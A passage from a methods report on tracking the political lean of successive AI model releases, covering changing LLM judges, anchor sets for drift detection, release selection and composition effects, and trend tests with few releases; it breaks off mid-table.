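The researchers settled on these thresholds after seeing part of their data, then tested them on a switch from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. The audit found a shifted scale, with the newer judge stricter by 0.45 standard deviations. A larger sample confirmed the direction but put the shift at 0.73. With Gemma, the audit overestimated the shift, putting it at 0.30 compared with 0.11 in the larger sample. The audit can therefore help researchers decide what to do about a new judge, but its set is too small and too carefully constructed to be a good basis for calculating a correction.

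A political version would need clearly left-wing and clearly right-wing answers in place of the sound and flawed proposals. It should also include balanced answers, hedged answers and refusals, since judges seem most likely to treat those differently.

### Is a newer judge a better one?

Researchers might accept the disruption if a newer judge were reliably better. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax as judges, using four sets of human judgments. Only the step from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size up gave a reliable gain, and only on two of the sets. Accuracy on one of those rose from 46 to 62 percent. No step between MiniMax releases made a significant difference, and no judge was best on all four sets.

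Two equally accurate judges can still disagree often. If both are right on 85 percent of yes-or-no verdicts but make their mistakes on different answers, they disagree on 30 percent. Upgrading the judge can therefore make a series of measurements less consistent without making it more accurate.

The better judges were less biased but still had some of the familiar faults. When the researchers swapped the order of the two answers being compared, the newest MiniMax model changed 14.7 percent of its verdicts and the smallest Qwen3 model changed 32 percent. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports that most of its 16 judges reversed more verdicts after a swap on a harder set of questions, and that the ranking of the judges changed from one set to another.

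Yang and colleagues also describe a mistake in their experiment where two judges debated. Their software recorded a vote for answer A whenever it couldn't read a first-round verdict. They hadn't kept the judges' full replies, so they couldn't tell how often this had happened or how much of the effect was real. Researchers should store the judge's complete output along with the answers it scored, and note every verdict the software couldn't read.

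### Catching a change that nobody announced

The judge sometimes changes without the researchers knowing. Vasilyev had five chatbot set-ups rate presidents' actions for a month and found three such changes. On six days, Claude Sonnet 5 gave its knowledge cutoff as August 2026 instead of January, and its ratings shifted on exactly those days. Mistral's ratings changed mid-month, when its interface changed, and stayed different. Claude Opus 5 became markedly more neutral on five days in the week before Opus 5.5 came out. Vasilyev used the consumer apps, where such changes are hardest to avoid. A judge called through the API under a dated model name should be steadier, but researchers still need a way to check whether it has changed.

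In *Who Drifted*, Yitao Li (2026) proposes an *anchor set*, a fixed collection of answers with fixed human labels. The current judge keeps rescoring these answers alongside the new ones. A change in the system being tested can't affect the anchor answers, because they have already been written. If the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels changes by more than chance would explain, the judge must have changed.

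Li's method runs two alarms, one on the new answers and one on the anchors. A stricter judge lowers the scores of both, so it can set off the first alarm before enough anchors have come in to set off the second. Li therefore adds a waiting period, which in the main version lasts for 300 answers:

- If neither alarm sounds, nothing has changed.
- If the anchor alarm sounds first, or during the waiting period after the other one, the verdict is that the judge changed.
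- If only the alarm on new answers has sounded by the end of the waiting period, the verdict is that the system changed.

Li tested the method in simulated streams of 1,200 chatbot replies or summaries, with 200 anchors and one anchor rescored for every five new answers. When the judge switched from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on chatbot replies and in 50 of 60 on summaries, and it never attributed the change to the system. The lack of misattributions is weaker evidence than it seems, because the newer judge was more lenient and the alarm on new answers responds only to falling scores.

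In a harder test, the judge stayed the same but was told to be stricter, which lowered most scores. The verdict was right in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot replies and in every run on summaries, where the shift was larger. In half of these runs, the system had also got worse. Li counts "judge" as the right verdict in those cases because the other alarm is unreliable once the judge has changed. Researchers would have to rescore the answers to find out whether the system had changed too.

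The number of anchors matters a lot. With 50 anchors and one for every 20 new answers, the method detected the switch to the newer Gemini model in only 4 of 60 runs. That switch moved average scores by up to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 7 points on the political scale used here. Many of the changes that opinion studies look for are smaller than that.

The judge can rescore the whole anchor set each time a release joins the series, so a continuous stream isn't needed. If its score for a single anchor typically changes by 10 points from one session to the next, about 200 anchors are enough to detect an average shift of 2 points with 80 percent power. Comparing the new scores with the judge's earlier ones is enough to reveal a change, and comparing them with the human labels shows whether the judge has moved closer to how people read the answers.

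Anchors also go out of date. A position that people labelled as centrist in 2024 may look left-wing or right-wing by 2028, so the judge's scores could drift from the labels because politics had moved. A pooled average can also miss a change in the judge on a single topic, such as immigration. Averaging each topic separately would show this, but each topic would then need enough anchors.

### A test that stays valid however often one looks

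Running an ordinary significance test on a judge every week makes a false alarm likely, even if the judge never changes. At the 5 percent level, each test has a 1 in 20 chance of a false alarm, so the probability of at least one over 36 independent weekly tests is 1 − 0.95³⁶, or 84 percent.

Yitao Li measured the problem by repeating a z-test after each new anchor score to compare the recent average with the usual one. When nothing had changed, the repeated test still raised a false alarm in 75 percent of the streams of chatbot replies and 67 percent of the streams of summaries.

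The alternative works like a bet. The researcher starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and, before each anchor score arrives, bets that the judge has shifted in a particular direction. For a shift to the right,

> new stake = old stake × (1 + λ × (gap − usual gap))

where the gap is the judge's score minus the human label, converted to a scale from 0 to 1, and λ is the size of the bet. With a usual gap of 0.50 and λ = 1, a gap of 0.60 multiplies the stake by 1.10 and a gap of 0.40 multiplies it by 0.90. As long as the judge hasn't changed, the gaps average 0.50 and the bet is fair, so the researcher can't expect to make money.

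In a fair game, the probability of ever turning a stake of 1 into 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the game lasts. A researcher who raises the alarm only when the stake reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5 percent chance of a false alarm over the whole series, even when checking after every score. If the judge has shifted and every gap is now 0.60, the stake passes 20 after 32 anchors. To watch for shifts in both directions, the researcher places two separate bets and waits for either stake to reach 40.

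In Li's experiments, this test raised false alarms in 3 percent of unchanged streams. It was slower than the z-test, typically needing 370 answers instead of 138 to detect the stricter instructions on chatbot replies, but the delay is reasonable because its alarms are reliable. A researcher who checks the judge only when a new release comes out makes only a few comparisons, and can use ordinary tests with a stricter threshold.

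### What a frozen judge can still get wrong

Even if the judge passes every check, it may still read the new release's answers less accurately than the old one's. The anchors can't reveal this because they include no answers from the new release.

Jiapeng Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, measured how often this happens across 20 pairs of successive versions of coding agents, such as the same agent running on GPT-5.1 and then GPT-5.2. Each version had tried to fix 250 real software faults, and automatic tests had shown which fixes worked. Three unchanged judges read the fixes and decided whether each would work. In 32 of the 60 comparisons, the judge's errors differed detectably between the two versions. In eight, the judge's verdicts indicated a change in quality that the test results couldn't establish.

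The judges also accepted broken fixes more often when they came from more capable agents, perhaps because those fixes look more convincing. In a separate set of customer-service conversations, one judge reversed a nine-point difference between two agents because it penalised a procedural habit that did not affect success. Hedging could mislead a judge in the same way when it scores political answers from successive releases.

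An obvious remedy is to measure the judge's error rates on the old release and correct the new release's score with them, but this can make things worse. Suppose half of each release's answers are left-wing. On the old release, the judge recognises 80 percent of the left-wing answers and wrongly calls 20 percent of the others left-wing, so it reports 50 percent, which happens to be right. The new release hedges more, and the judge wrongly calls 30 percent of its other answers left-wing. It now reports 55 percent:

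> 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.55

The uncorrected comparison is therefore wrong by 5 points. The standard correction subtracts the old false-positive rate and divides by the difference between the two old rates:

> (0.55 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.583

The corrected comparison is wrong by 8.3 points because dividing by 0.6 enlarged an error that the correction could not remove. In Jiapeng Li's data, corrections of this kind raised the typical error in a comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points.

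*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) warns about the same weakness in judges of search engines. Researchers usually validate such judges on older systems and then use them to find the best new systems. The paper recommends that researchers keep collecting recent systems and repeat the validation on them.

### The judge's family and its politics

Judges tend to prefer text from their own model family. Dietz and colleagues suggest reserving one family for judging only, which is hard when a study covers every major developer. *Beyond Leaderboards* gives similar advice but reports that its own chatbot test used a judge from the same family as one of the compared models. Within one developer's release line, the preference might be strongest for the release most like the judge, which would produce a bump in the series around that release.

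The problem gets worse if a developer uses the judge while building the model. Dietz and colleagues used the same judge to reorder search systems' results and then to grade them. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 with the judge, but between 0.68 and 0.72 with human labels. Similarly, if OpenAI trained a release to do well on its own bias test, the score could improve much more than people's impressions of the answers.

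Judges also have political leanings. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that in a *Washington Post* test, GPT-5.5 gave the most skewed answers, while Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides 93 percent of the time. Stanford GSB describes a study in which Americans perceived a left-wing slant four times as strong in OpenAI's models as in Google's. A model whose answers lean left doesn't necessarily show the same lean when it scores other models' answers. But if judges score their own position as neutral, replacing a GPT judge with a Gemini one would move the neutral point for every score.

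A judge with a constant political leaning distorts comparisons between releases less than one whose leaning changes, but it could still hide a change in the model. If a left-leaning judge gives nearly the same score to a moderately left-wing answer and a balanced one, the model's score will hardly change when a new release moves from the first to the second.

Using a panel of judges from different developers, as many researchers would, helps less than adding independent judges would, because the judges' errors are correlated. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that the errors of six leading judges had an average correlation of 0.44 on one benchmark, which makes them equivalent to about 1.9 independent judges (6 / (1 + 5 × 0.44)). Asking one judge repeatedly helps even less. In Yang and colleagues' tests, taking the majority of five votes from the smallest Qwen3 model raised its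 accuracy from 46.3 to 48.2 percent.

The members of a panel also have to stay the same. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had models from seven developers score 1,946 transcripts of companies' calls with analysts on 13 measures, including political risk. The models' rankings of the transcripts had an average correlation of only 0.52. Averaging the scores of all seven models gave dependable rankings on ten of the measures but dependable score levels on only five. Replacing one member of a panel could therefore make the results jump even if the opinions being measured had not changed.

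### Do constant errors cancel?

Kaplan's argument that constant judge errors cancel is correct for a judge that places every answer a fixed distance too far left, but only partly correct for one that sorts answers into categories. With the old error rates in the example above, the judge correctly labels 80 percent of left-wing answers and mislabels 20 percent of the rest as left-wing. If the true share of left-wing answers rose by 10 points, the judge would correctly report a rise, but of only 6 points.

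The bigger question is whether the errors stay the same from release to release. Kaplan had good reason to expect the errors to stay the same, because the experiment compared copies of one small model that differed only in their training data. Successive commercial releases also differ in the length, formatting, tone and caution of their answers. In that respect they are more like Jiapeng Li's coding agents, where the errors differed detectably in about half of the comparisons.

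Coding tasks may exaggerate the problem, though, because the judges had to predict whether software would work without running it, and a broken fix can look correct. A political stance is usually visible in the text. It is therefore fair to assume that the judge's errors cancel out when the shift is large and the answers are similar in style. That assumption is poor for a shift of two or three points between releases that write differently, since even the uncorrected comparisons in Jiapeng Li's study were typically off by 3.8 points.

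None of the studies that replaced or audited a judge scored political stances. Zhang and Yang's judges rated research proposals, Yitao Li's rated replies and summaries, Yang and colleagues' mostly chose the better of two answers, and Jiapeng Li's predicted whether an agent had succeeded. Vasilyev's chatbots judged political material, but they rated presidents' actions, not other models' answers. Boustanifar and Mansouri's measure of political risk concerns threats to a business.

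The reasoning behind anchors, rescoring and overlap applies to any kind of score, but the numbers from these studies can't be used to estimate how far a typical change of judge would move a left–right score. Stance also lacks the outside standard that some of these studies had, such as a test of whether a piece of software works. People of different politics may disagree about whether an answer leans left.

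### Fresh labels for both releases

Only new human labels can show whether the judge scores two releases equally accurately. The researchers take both releases' answers to a sample of items and have people label them without knowing which release produced each answer. The labellers should include people from the political left and right. If the labels show the same change as the judge's scores, within sampling error, the judge is probably treating the releases alike.

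The human-labelled sample has to be large enough to measure the change almost by itself. Statistical methods can combine a few human labels with many judge scores, but in Jiapeng Li's tests with 80 labelled tasks, adding the judge's scores narrowed the interval by only 5 percent.

People's standards drift as well. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) analysed votes by people who compared two models' replies and could call both bad. "Both bad" votes became more common for 17 of 18 models that had not changed. The average rise across all 18 was 1.40 percentage points a month, of which 0.19 points remained after the researchers subtracted the trend in votes on other unchanged models. A researcher who compares labels from 2024 with labels from 2026 could mistake such drift for a change in the models. The same people should therefore label both releases' answers in the same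 sessions, in mixed order.

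## Which releases enter the series, and how does that choice shape the trend?

The choice of releases can distort a trend even when the questions stay the same and the judge is reliable. Developers release only some of the versions they train and later withdraw some of those, and researchers test only a few of those still available. Any of these steps can favour models that lean one way.

Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, tested 23 releases from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI with one instrument. They paired 50 left-wing topics with right-wing counterparts, such as gun control with Second Amendment rights, and asked each model to argue that each topic is good and that it is bad. GPT-5.5 then judged how evenly the model had framed the two sides and how helpful its answers were. The average of these two scores runs from 0 to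 100. It doesn't show whether a model leans left or right, but it does show how much the choice of releases can matter:

| OpenAI releases compared | Scores | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, GPT-5 | 40.4, 47.2, 61.0, 64.7 | Steady rise |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 | 64.7, 52.1, 43.0 | Steady fall |
| GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 | 40.8, 40.4, 43.0 | Almost no change |

The last row contains three of the four releases that Aksoy and colleagues used to study political lean. Their series has no release between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, so it couldn't have shown a rise and fall between the two. Nobody knows whether the political lean of OpenAI's models followed the same path as these scores.

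Other release lines are less sensitive to the choice. The Claude Opus scores rise from 36.5 for Claude 3 Opus to 51.8 for Opus 4.7 with only small dips, so almost any two releases from that line would show an increase.

### What is left to test

Researchers who start a series late can test only the models that are still available. Because developers retire closed models, a series begun in 2026 and extended back to 2023 will probably rely on open models for the early years and include more closed ones later. Open models that researchers can run themselves also tend to be small. The mix of models therefore changes along the series, and any political difference between the two kinds will look like a change over time.

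Researchers then choose from the available models, often by popularity. Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) picked the most popular open models on Hugging Face for *Large Means Left*. That is sensible for a study of what people use now, but in a historical series, the old models that people still download may not be typical of their year.

### When the average moves but no model does

Take three developers' scores on the economic axis of the Political Compass. Two of them stay at −4 throughout, and a third enters in the last year at +2:

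| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Developer B | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Developer C | | | +2 |
| Pooled average | −4 | −4 | −2 |
| Average change within release lines | | 0 | 0 |
| Average weighted by use, if C has 5 percent of users | −4 | −4 | −3.7 |

The pooled average moves two points to the right although no release line has moved. This is a *composition effect*, a change in an average caused by a change in which members it includes. A composition effect can also hide a real shift. If A and B both moved from −4 to −3 while a new developer entered at −6, the pooled average would stay at −4.

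In *PoliticsBench*, adding Grok to the other seven models lowers the average by 3 to 6 points, which a reader could mistake for a general move to the right.

The three averages in the table measure different things. The pooled average describes the models on the market, counting each one equally. The within-line average shows whether developers have changed their own models, which is what people usually mean when they say that "models are drifting". The weighted average describes what users encounter, so it can change even when the models and the list of developers stay the same. If C's share of users grew from 5 to 20 percent, the weighted average would rise from −3.7 to −2.8.

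Pooling also gives more weight to developers that release more often. Phan and colleagues tested ten OpenAI releases but only two from Google, so a single line through all 23 points would reflect OpenAI much more than Google. Averaging within each developer before pooling avoids this.

Good weights are hard to find. Exler and colleagues list monthly downloads for each model, but a model downloaded once may serve a million people or none. The number of users is a better guide, though the share of political conversations may differ between chatbots. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 5.75 percent of US conversations in the Claude app touch on politics, public policy or social issues, and about 0.51 percent concern elections or voting. A study of political influence would need the same figures from every developer. Without them, researchers can try several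 plausible sets of weights and see whether the trend changes direction.

### Bigger models and later models

Two releases rarely differ only in release date. The newer one may also be larger, reason before answering, have a different price or be trained with a different method.

Exler and colleagues measured the effect of model size with the Wahl-O-Mat, a German website that compares voters' answers on 38 statements with the positions of political parties. They asked seven open models to respond to the statements with "yes", "neutral" or "no", in German and in English. They then used each model's agreement with the parties to construct an imaginary parliament and calculate its average position, where 0 percent is the centre and 100 percent is the far left of the chamber.

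All the models scored left of centre, and larger ones were further left. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) averaged 9 percent, those with 32 billion averaged 14 percent, and the largest averaged 22 percent. Release date mattered much less, with Llama 3 models about 3 points further left than Llama 2 models of similar size.

If a developer released a small model one year, a medium one the next and a large one the year after, scores of 9, 14 and 22 percent would look like a steady move to the left, even though the same three models could have come out on a single day. The choice of sizes can also reverse the result. As a rough estimate, adding the effects of size and release together gives a shift of about 16 points to the left between a small Llama 2 and a large Llama 3, but about 10 points to the right between a large Llama 2 and a small Llama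 3.

There are only seven models, and their size varies along with other differences. Both 32-billion-parameter models reason before answering and come from different developers than the rest, so the four Llama models provide most of the useful evidence about size. Small models may also score near the centre only because their answers are more random, as with the smallest Gemma model. Elections can also move every model's score, because the scale includes only parties that currently sit in parliament.

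Mixing reasoning and non-reasoning models in a series can produce a similar false trend. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and o3 within the same week in April 2025, yet Phan and colleagues scored them 13.8 points apart. Time can't explain that difference. One likely cause is that o3 reasons before it answers and GPT-4.1 does not, though the two models differ in other ways.

### Should researchers adjust for size?

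Whether to adjust for model size depends on the claim. A study of what ChatGPT tells its users should not adjust for it. If OpenAI replaces a small model with a large one and the answers move left, users see that shift whatever caused it. Adjusting for size would remove part of the change the study is meant to measure.

A study of whether developers have changed their political training should compare models of equal size, because a larger model could answer differently even if that training stayed the same. Researchers should also adjust for size when their own selection of models created the difference, as when a developer sold small and large models in both years but the study tested a small one in the first year and a large one in the second.

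To adjust for model size, researchers need data from developers that release several sizes at once, as Meta did with Llama 2 and Llama 3. When every release in a line is larger than the last, size and date rise together, and no statistical method can separate their effects on the answers. Developers usually keep the sizes of closed models secret, so price tier is the best available substitute. A series might follow Claude Haiku or Claude Opus, for example, but not switch from one to the other. Size can still change within a tier, because a developer can sell a much larger model under the old tier's name.

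### What the developers' own tests report

Developers now measure their models' political behaviour before release, so they could use the results to choose which versions to release. They also have a motive to do so. According to Fortune (2025), AI companies have to deal with the Trump administration's procurement rules, and complaints about bias can become business risks.

OpenAI published its test in October 2025. It covers 100 topics with five questions each, ranging from an emotionally charged liberal version to an emotionally charged conservative one. The judge looks for five faults: one-sided coverage, personal opinions, dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI's headline result was a 30 percent improvement with GPT-5, but earlier models differed by nearly as much. GPT-4o scored 0.107, and o3, which came out almost a year later, scored 0.138,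 where higher scores mean more bias. A series with only those two releases would show bias rising by 29 percent.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) used a different design, with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, such as requests to argue for a Democratic and for a Republican healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the tested model engaged equally well with both requests. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95 percent and Sonnet 4.5 scored 94. Among competitors, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97, Grok 4 96, GPT-5 89 and Llama 4 66.

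Anthropic's newer results include 95 percent for Opus 4.7 and 96 percent for Sonnet 4.6, both from *An update on our election safeguards* (2026). The September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1 reports 98.3 percent, compared with 94.9 percent for Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 describes it as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5. Anthropic's October post gives 99 percent for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026).

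The scores, which go from 94 percent to 99, don't form one series because the 2025 scores include the Claude app's system prompt and the two Mythos scores do not. Anthropic also notes in the Mythos 5.1 card that its results for earlier models differ from those in previous cards because of "routine evaluation updates". OpenAI similarly warns in its preview card for GPT-5.6 that the comparison values for older models come from recent snapshots and may not match those in previous cards.

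The comparison between the two Mythos models is more reliable, because both scores come from the same card and the same set-up. The 3.4-point difference would be about five standard errors if the 1,350 pairs were independent, but many pairs share a topic, so the true figure is somewhat lower. Anthropic traces the improvement to requests for humorous political stories and requests to persuade the user, so it doesn't reflect a change across all kinds of task.

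Scores depend on the test set-up. Phan and colleagues ran Anthropic's public test with their own set-up and got 90 percent for Opus 4.7, five points below Anthropic's figure. That gap is as large as the whole apparent rise from 94 to 99. The Stochastic Parrot, an automated news site, wrote 36 pairs of its own, and an outside judge found two of the new Claude models even-handed on 34 to 36 of them. Even 36 out of 36 would be compatible with a true rate of about 90 percent, so a test this small can't distinguish 99 percent from 94.

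Like OpenAI's bias score, even-handedness doesn't show which way a model leans politically, and a model that treats both sides equally badly can score well on it.

### Why the chosen version looks better than it is

Choosing a release by its score also inflates the score. Imagine five candidate versions that are equally good, each measured with random error that has a standard deviation of 2 points. Ranked from worst to best, their scores will on average be 2.3 points too low, 1.0 too low, about right, 1.0 too high and 2.3 too high. The developer releases the last one:

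> expected overstatement = 1.16 × 2 = 2.3 points

Here 1.16 is the average value of the highest of five random draws from a standard bell curve. The candidate's measurement was high by luck, and a new one would on average equal its true level.

If every release is selected in the same way, selection inflates each score by the same amount and doesn't bias the difference between releases. A change in the selection process can create a false improvement. When a developer starts selecting releases on a score, that score rises once by 2.3 points, because the older releases weren't selected that way. Increasing the number of candidates from two to ten raises the inflation from 1.1 to 3.1 points.

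Selection can also produce real improvement. If the candidates' true scores also vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the winner will look about 3.3 points better than the average candidate, and half of that advantage will be real. In their posts, OpenAI and Anthropic describe training for the trait they measure, but not choosing between candidates in this way. OpenAI built its evaluation to "test and train" its models, and since early 2024 Anthropic has rewarded Claude for traits such as answering so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal.

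Training of this kind can work quickly. Phan and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3-14B on about 1,000 prompts, rewarding balanced framing and helpfulness. Its score on Anthropic's public test, which uses quite different requests, rose from 82 to 98 percent. Its choices between US policies also moved toward the centre, from −8.1 to −5.0 on a scale where Bernie Sanders is at −11.4 and Donald Trump at +9.7. So training for even-handedness can change how a model responds to prompts it wasn't trained on, and a higher score after such training may reflect a real change.

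*Unpublished items* help to distinguish a general improvement from one limited to the test, because a developer can't train on questions it has never seen or use them to choose between candidates. They are also better than repeating the public test. Repeating it removes the chance variation in a particular set of answers, but a candidate that happens to suit the public items will suit them again.

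If a new release improves by 5 points on public items and by 1 point on comparable unpublished ones, most of the improvement is probably specific to the public test. If it improves by 5 on both, the change is more general. But critics can't check hidden items for loaded wording, and sending the items through a developer's API reveals them to the developer. A reasonable compromise is to use each hidden set for a limited time and then publish it.

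### Following one model through its training

Researchers can avoid choosing releases by studying *checkpoints*, the intermediate versions that a training run produces. Developers seldom share these for commercial models, so Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) made their own for *Value Drifts* from four open Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

The researchers first trained each model on example conversations, a stage called *supervised fine-tuning*, and saved a checkpoint every 100 or 500 steps. They then used *preference optimisation*, in which the model learns from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. They asked each checkpoint 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and collected five answers to each question. GPT-4o estimated the probability that an answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral.

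Bhatia and colleagues use two measures. *Drift magnitude* is the change in the average probability of a stance:

> drift magnitude = probability at the later checkpoint − probability at the earlier checkpoint

For example, if neutral answers go from 0.20 to 0.58, the drift magnitude is 0.38. *Drift time* is the fraction of training steps that pass before the stance comes within a 95 percent confidence interval of its highest or lowest level.

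Supervised fine-tuning changed stances a lot, and early. The smaller Llama model became more neutral on immigration by 0.38 when trained on WildChat, a set of real chatbot conversations. Its drift time was 0.09, meaning that nearly all of the change came in the first tenth of training. When trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks, the same model hardly became more neutral (0.01) and supported immigration more often (0.15). The answers in WildChat come from GPT-3.5, which often gave neutral replies or refused, so the Llama model probably learned to do the same, although neither dataset's makers set out to teach political views.

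Preference optimisation usually changed little after that. The researchers think this is because the preferred and rejected answers in common datasets express nearly the same values, so the model has little to learn from the contrast. When they built pairs with clearly different values, stances moved, and how much depended on the training algorithm. This fits Phan and colleagues' result, since their rewards also differed sharply between slanted and balanced answers.

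These experiments suggest that a developer changing its example conversations to make a model more useful could accidentally change how often the model takes a side, producing a step between releases. They also suggest that picking a slightly later checkpoint from one fine-tuning run matters less than picking a run with different data, because stances settle early.

The study can't show whether commercial models' opinions follow a trend across releases. It covers small models, public datasets and only the later stages of training, so it leaves out what models learn from the much larger body of text used in pretraining. Its results also depend on labels from GPT-4o, 100 of which the researchers checked by hand. A series of checkpoints avoids release selection because it tracks how one model came to answer as it does, rather than how a developer's products change over the years.

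### Deciding in advance what to include

Researchers should write down which releases will enter the series before they see any scores. The rules should leave as little as possible to judgment:

| Decision | Example of a rule |
|---|---|
| Releases | Every general-purpose text model that the developer's changelog lists between two fixed dates |
| Tier | The same price tier throughout, with other tiers as separate lines |
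| Reasoning | The default setting and the lowest one, reported separately |
| Timing | A dated snapshot, tested within two weeks of launch |
| New developers | A new line, which never enters an existing average |
| Missing releases | A visible gap, with the reason |
| Main result | Average change within lines, with pooled and weighted averages alongside |

Testing every release may cost too much. Researchers can test fewer by following a single model tier, which also keeps them from picking convenient models. They need a rule for preview versions too, because a developer may replace one within weeks. Without a rule, readers can't tell why a series includes some previews but not others.

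A retrospective study can't be fully blind, since the researchers have probably read earlier results. They can still start from an official list of releases and explain each omission. If the selection rules have to change later, for example because a developer abolishes a tier, the researchers should report the series under both the old and the new rules for as long as both can be applied.

Researchers should also repeat the analysis without each release in turn, and with different first and last releases. They should choose the last release as carefully as the first. In Phan and colleagues' scores, a series that begins with GPT-4o rises 24.3 points if it ends at GPT-5, 2.6 points if it ends at GPT-5.2, and 16.8 points if it ends at GPT-5.5.

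## Which statistical tests can show a trend over a few releases?

Suppose researchers choose four releases in advance and give each one the same 60 items, in six wordings with five repeats of each. The resulting 7,200 answers let them estimate quite precisely where each release stands on those items. But a trend is a pattern across successive releases, and the study has only four of those. A test for a trend must therefore use the release as its *unit of analysis*, meaning what it counts as one independent observation.

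With only a few releases, researchers often count smaller units, such as comparisons on single faults. *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (Bosnjakovic, 2026) had 18 models fill in blanks in short scenarios that measured faults such as sycophancy. It then compared an older and a newer model from each of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI on up to eight faults. The newer model scored lower in 26 of 30 comparisons, with a reported *p-value* of 0.00003. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real pattern, which here means that each comparison was a coin toss.

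But the 30 comparisons come from only four pairs of models, and they are not independent. A developer that trains its model to flatter users less will probably lower its scores on several kinds of sycophancy at once. If each pair counts once, the newer model did better on most faults in all four pairs, and the p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125. The 2 is included because four results in the opposite direction would have been equally strong evidence of a change. The improvement may well be real, but four pairs are too few to establish it. One of the pairs also compares a Claude Sonnet with a smaller Claude Haiku.

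*PowerBench* (2026), which measures bias in how models respond to requests that would shift power, has a better design. It calculates one bias score for each of 24 models and then tests the average of those scores. The equivalent for a release series is to combine all of a release's answers into one score before testing for a trend.

### Counting pairs in order

Kendall's rank test uses only the order of the scores. For every pair of releases, the researcher notes whether the later one scored higher or lower than the earlier one:

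> tau = (pairs that rise − pairs that fall) / number of pairs

Suppose four releases score 50, 47, 48 and 44 on the 100-point left–right scale. The later release scores lower in five of the six pairs and higher in one, so Kendall's tau is (1 − 5)/6 = −0.67. Tau ranges from −1 for a series that always falls to +1 for one that always rises.

The p-value comes from a *permutation test*. The researcher lists every order in which the same scores could have appeared. If the scores are unrelated to the release dates, all the orders are equally likely. Four scores have 24 possible orders, and eight of them have a tau at least as far from zero as −0.67, so p is 8/24 = 0.33. Even four scores that always rise or always fall give a p of 2/24 = 0.083, because those two orders have taus equally far from zero.

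The middle column of this table gives the smallest two-sided p-value the test can produce when no scores are tied. The last column is based on a different assumption, explained below.

| Releases | Chance of a perfect line if the order is arbitrary | Chance of a perfect line if each release takes a random step from the last |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.083 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.017 | 0.125 |
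| 6 | 0.0028 | 0.063 |
| 7 | 0.0004 | 0.031 |

A study needs at least five releases to show a trend at the usual 5 percent level. With five, the results must rise every time or fall every time, because a single swap between neighbours raises the p-value to 0.083. With six, a trend with one such swap is still significant (p = 0.017).

Collecting more answers per release cannot lower these limits. Aksoy and colleagues collected 4,000 answers, but from only four OpenAI releases, so no ordering of their scores could reach the 5 percent level on this test. Levy Yeyati and colleagues tested three releases and found that English social scores became more libertarian with each one, but three scores would steadily rise or fall a third of the time by chance. Both studies can still show that one release differs from another, because the evidence for that depends on the number of items and wordings.

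### When each release inherits from the last

The permutation test assumes that every order of the scores was equally likely. That may be wrong if a developer builds each release partly from the one before, by reusing its training data, its example conversations or even its parameters. In the extreme case, called a *random walk*, each release has the position of its predecessor plus a random step to the left or right.

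A random walk often looks like a trend. If each release's score is equally likely to rise or fall from the previous one, four releases will all move in the same direction with a probability of 2 × (1/2)³ = 25 percent. That is three times the 8.3 percent probability when all orderings of the four scores are equally likely. Under a random walk, it takes seven releases moving in the same direction to bring the probability below 5 percent.

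If models' opinions follow a random walk, the newest release can be further left than the oldest without any underlying trend to the left. The next release is still as likely to move right as left, so the difference is real but doesn't support a forecast that models will keep moving left.

Nobody has measured how strongly political opinions carry over between releases, but some evidence comes from much simpler answers. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) gave 105 models 96 prompts such as "Name a tree" and compared their one-word replies. Models from the same family shared unusual answers more often than their general habits would explain. For 56 of 93 models, the closest match was from the same family, compared with about 43 expected from those habits alone.

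A release can also answer very differently from the earlier model it was built on. Parikh measures how unexpected a model's answers are, given the other models' answers, in bits. Each extra bit means the answers are half as likely on average. DeepSeek's V3-0324 scored 1.61. V3.2, which was developed from it through further training, scored 3.23 and was among the least conventional models in the study.

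Linguists have a similar problem, because related languages share features through common descent. *Computational Typology* (2025) explains that giving each language family its own average accounts for only part of this dependence, since it ignores which languages within the family are closest. Linguists can instead use a family tree. For closed models, outsiders usually don't know which release was built from which, so the practical choice is to report the p-value both with and without the assumption that the order is arbitrary. A result that is significant only under that assumption depends on something researchers can't check.

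### Testing the average step

If releases do inherit from one another, it makes more sense to test the steps between them than their positions. The researcher divides the average step by its standard error:

> t = average step / (standard deviation of the steps / √number of steps)

Take the earlier invented series of six releases, one with a steady trend and one with a single jump:

| | Scores | Average step | Kendall's p | Average-step p |
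|---|---|---|---|---|
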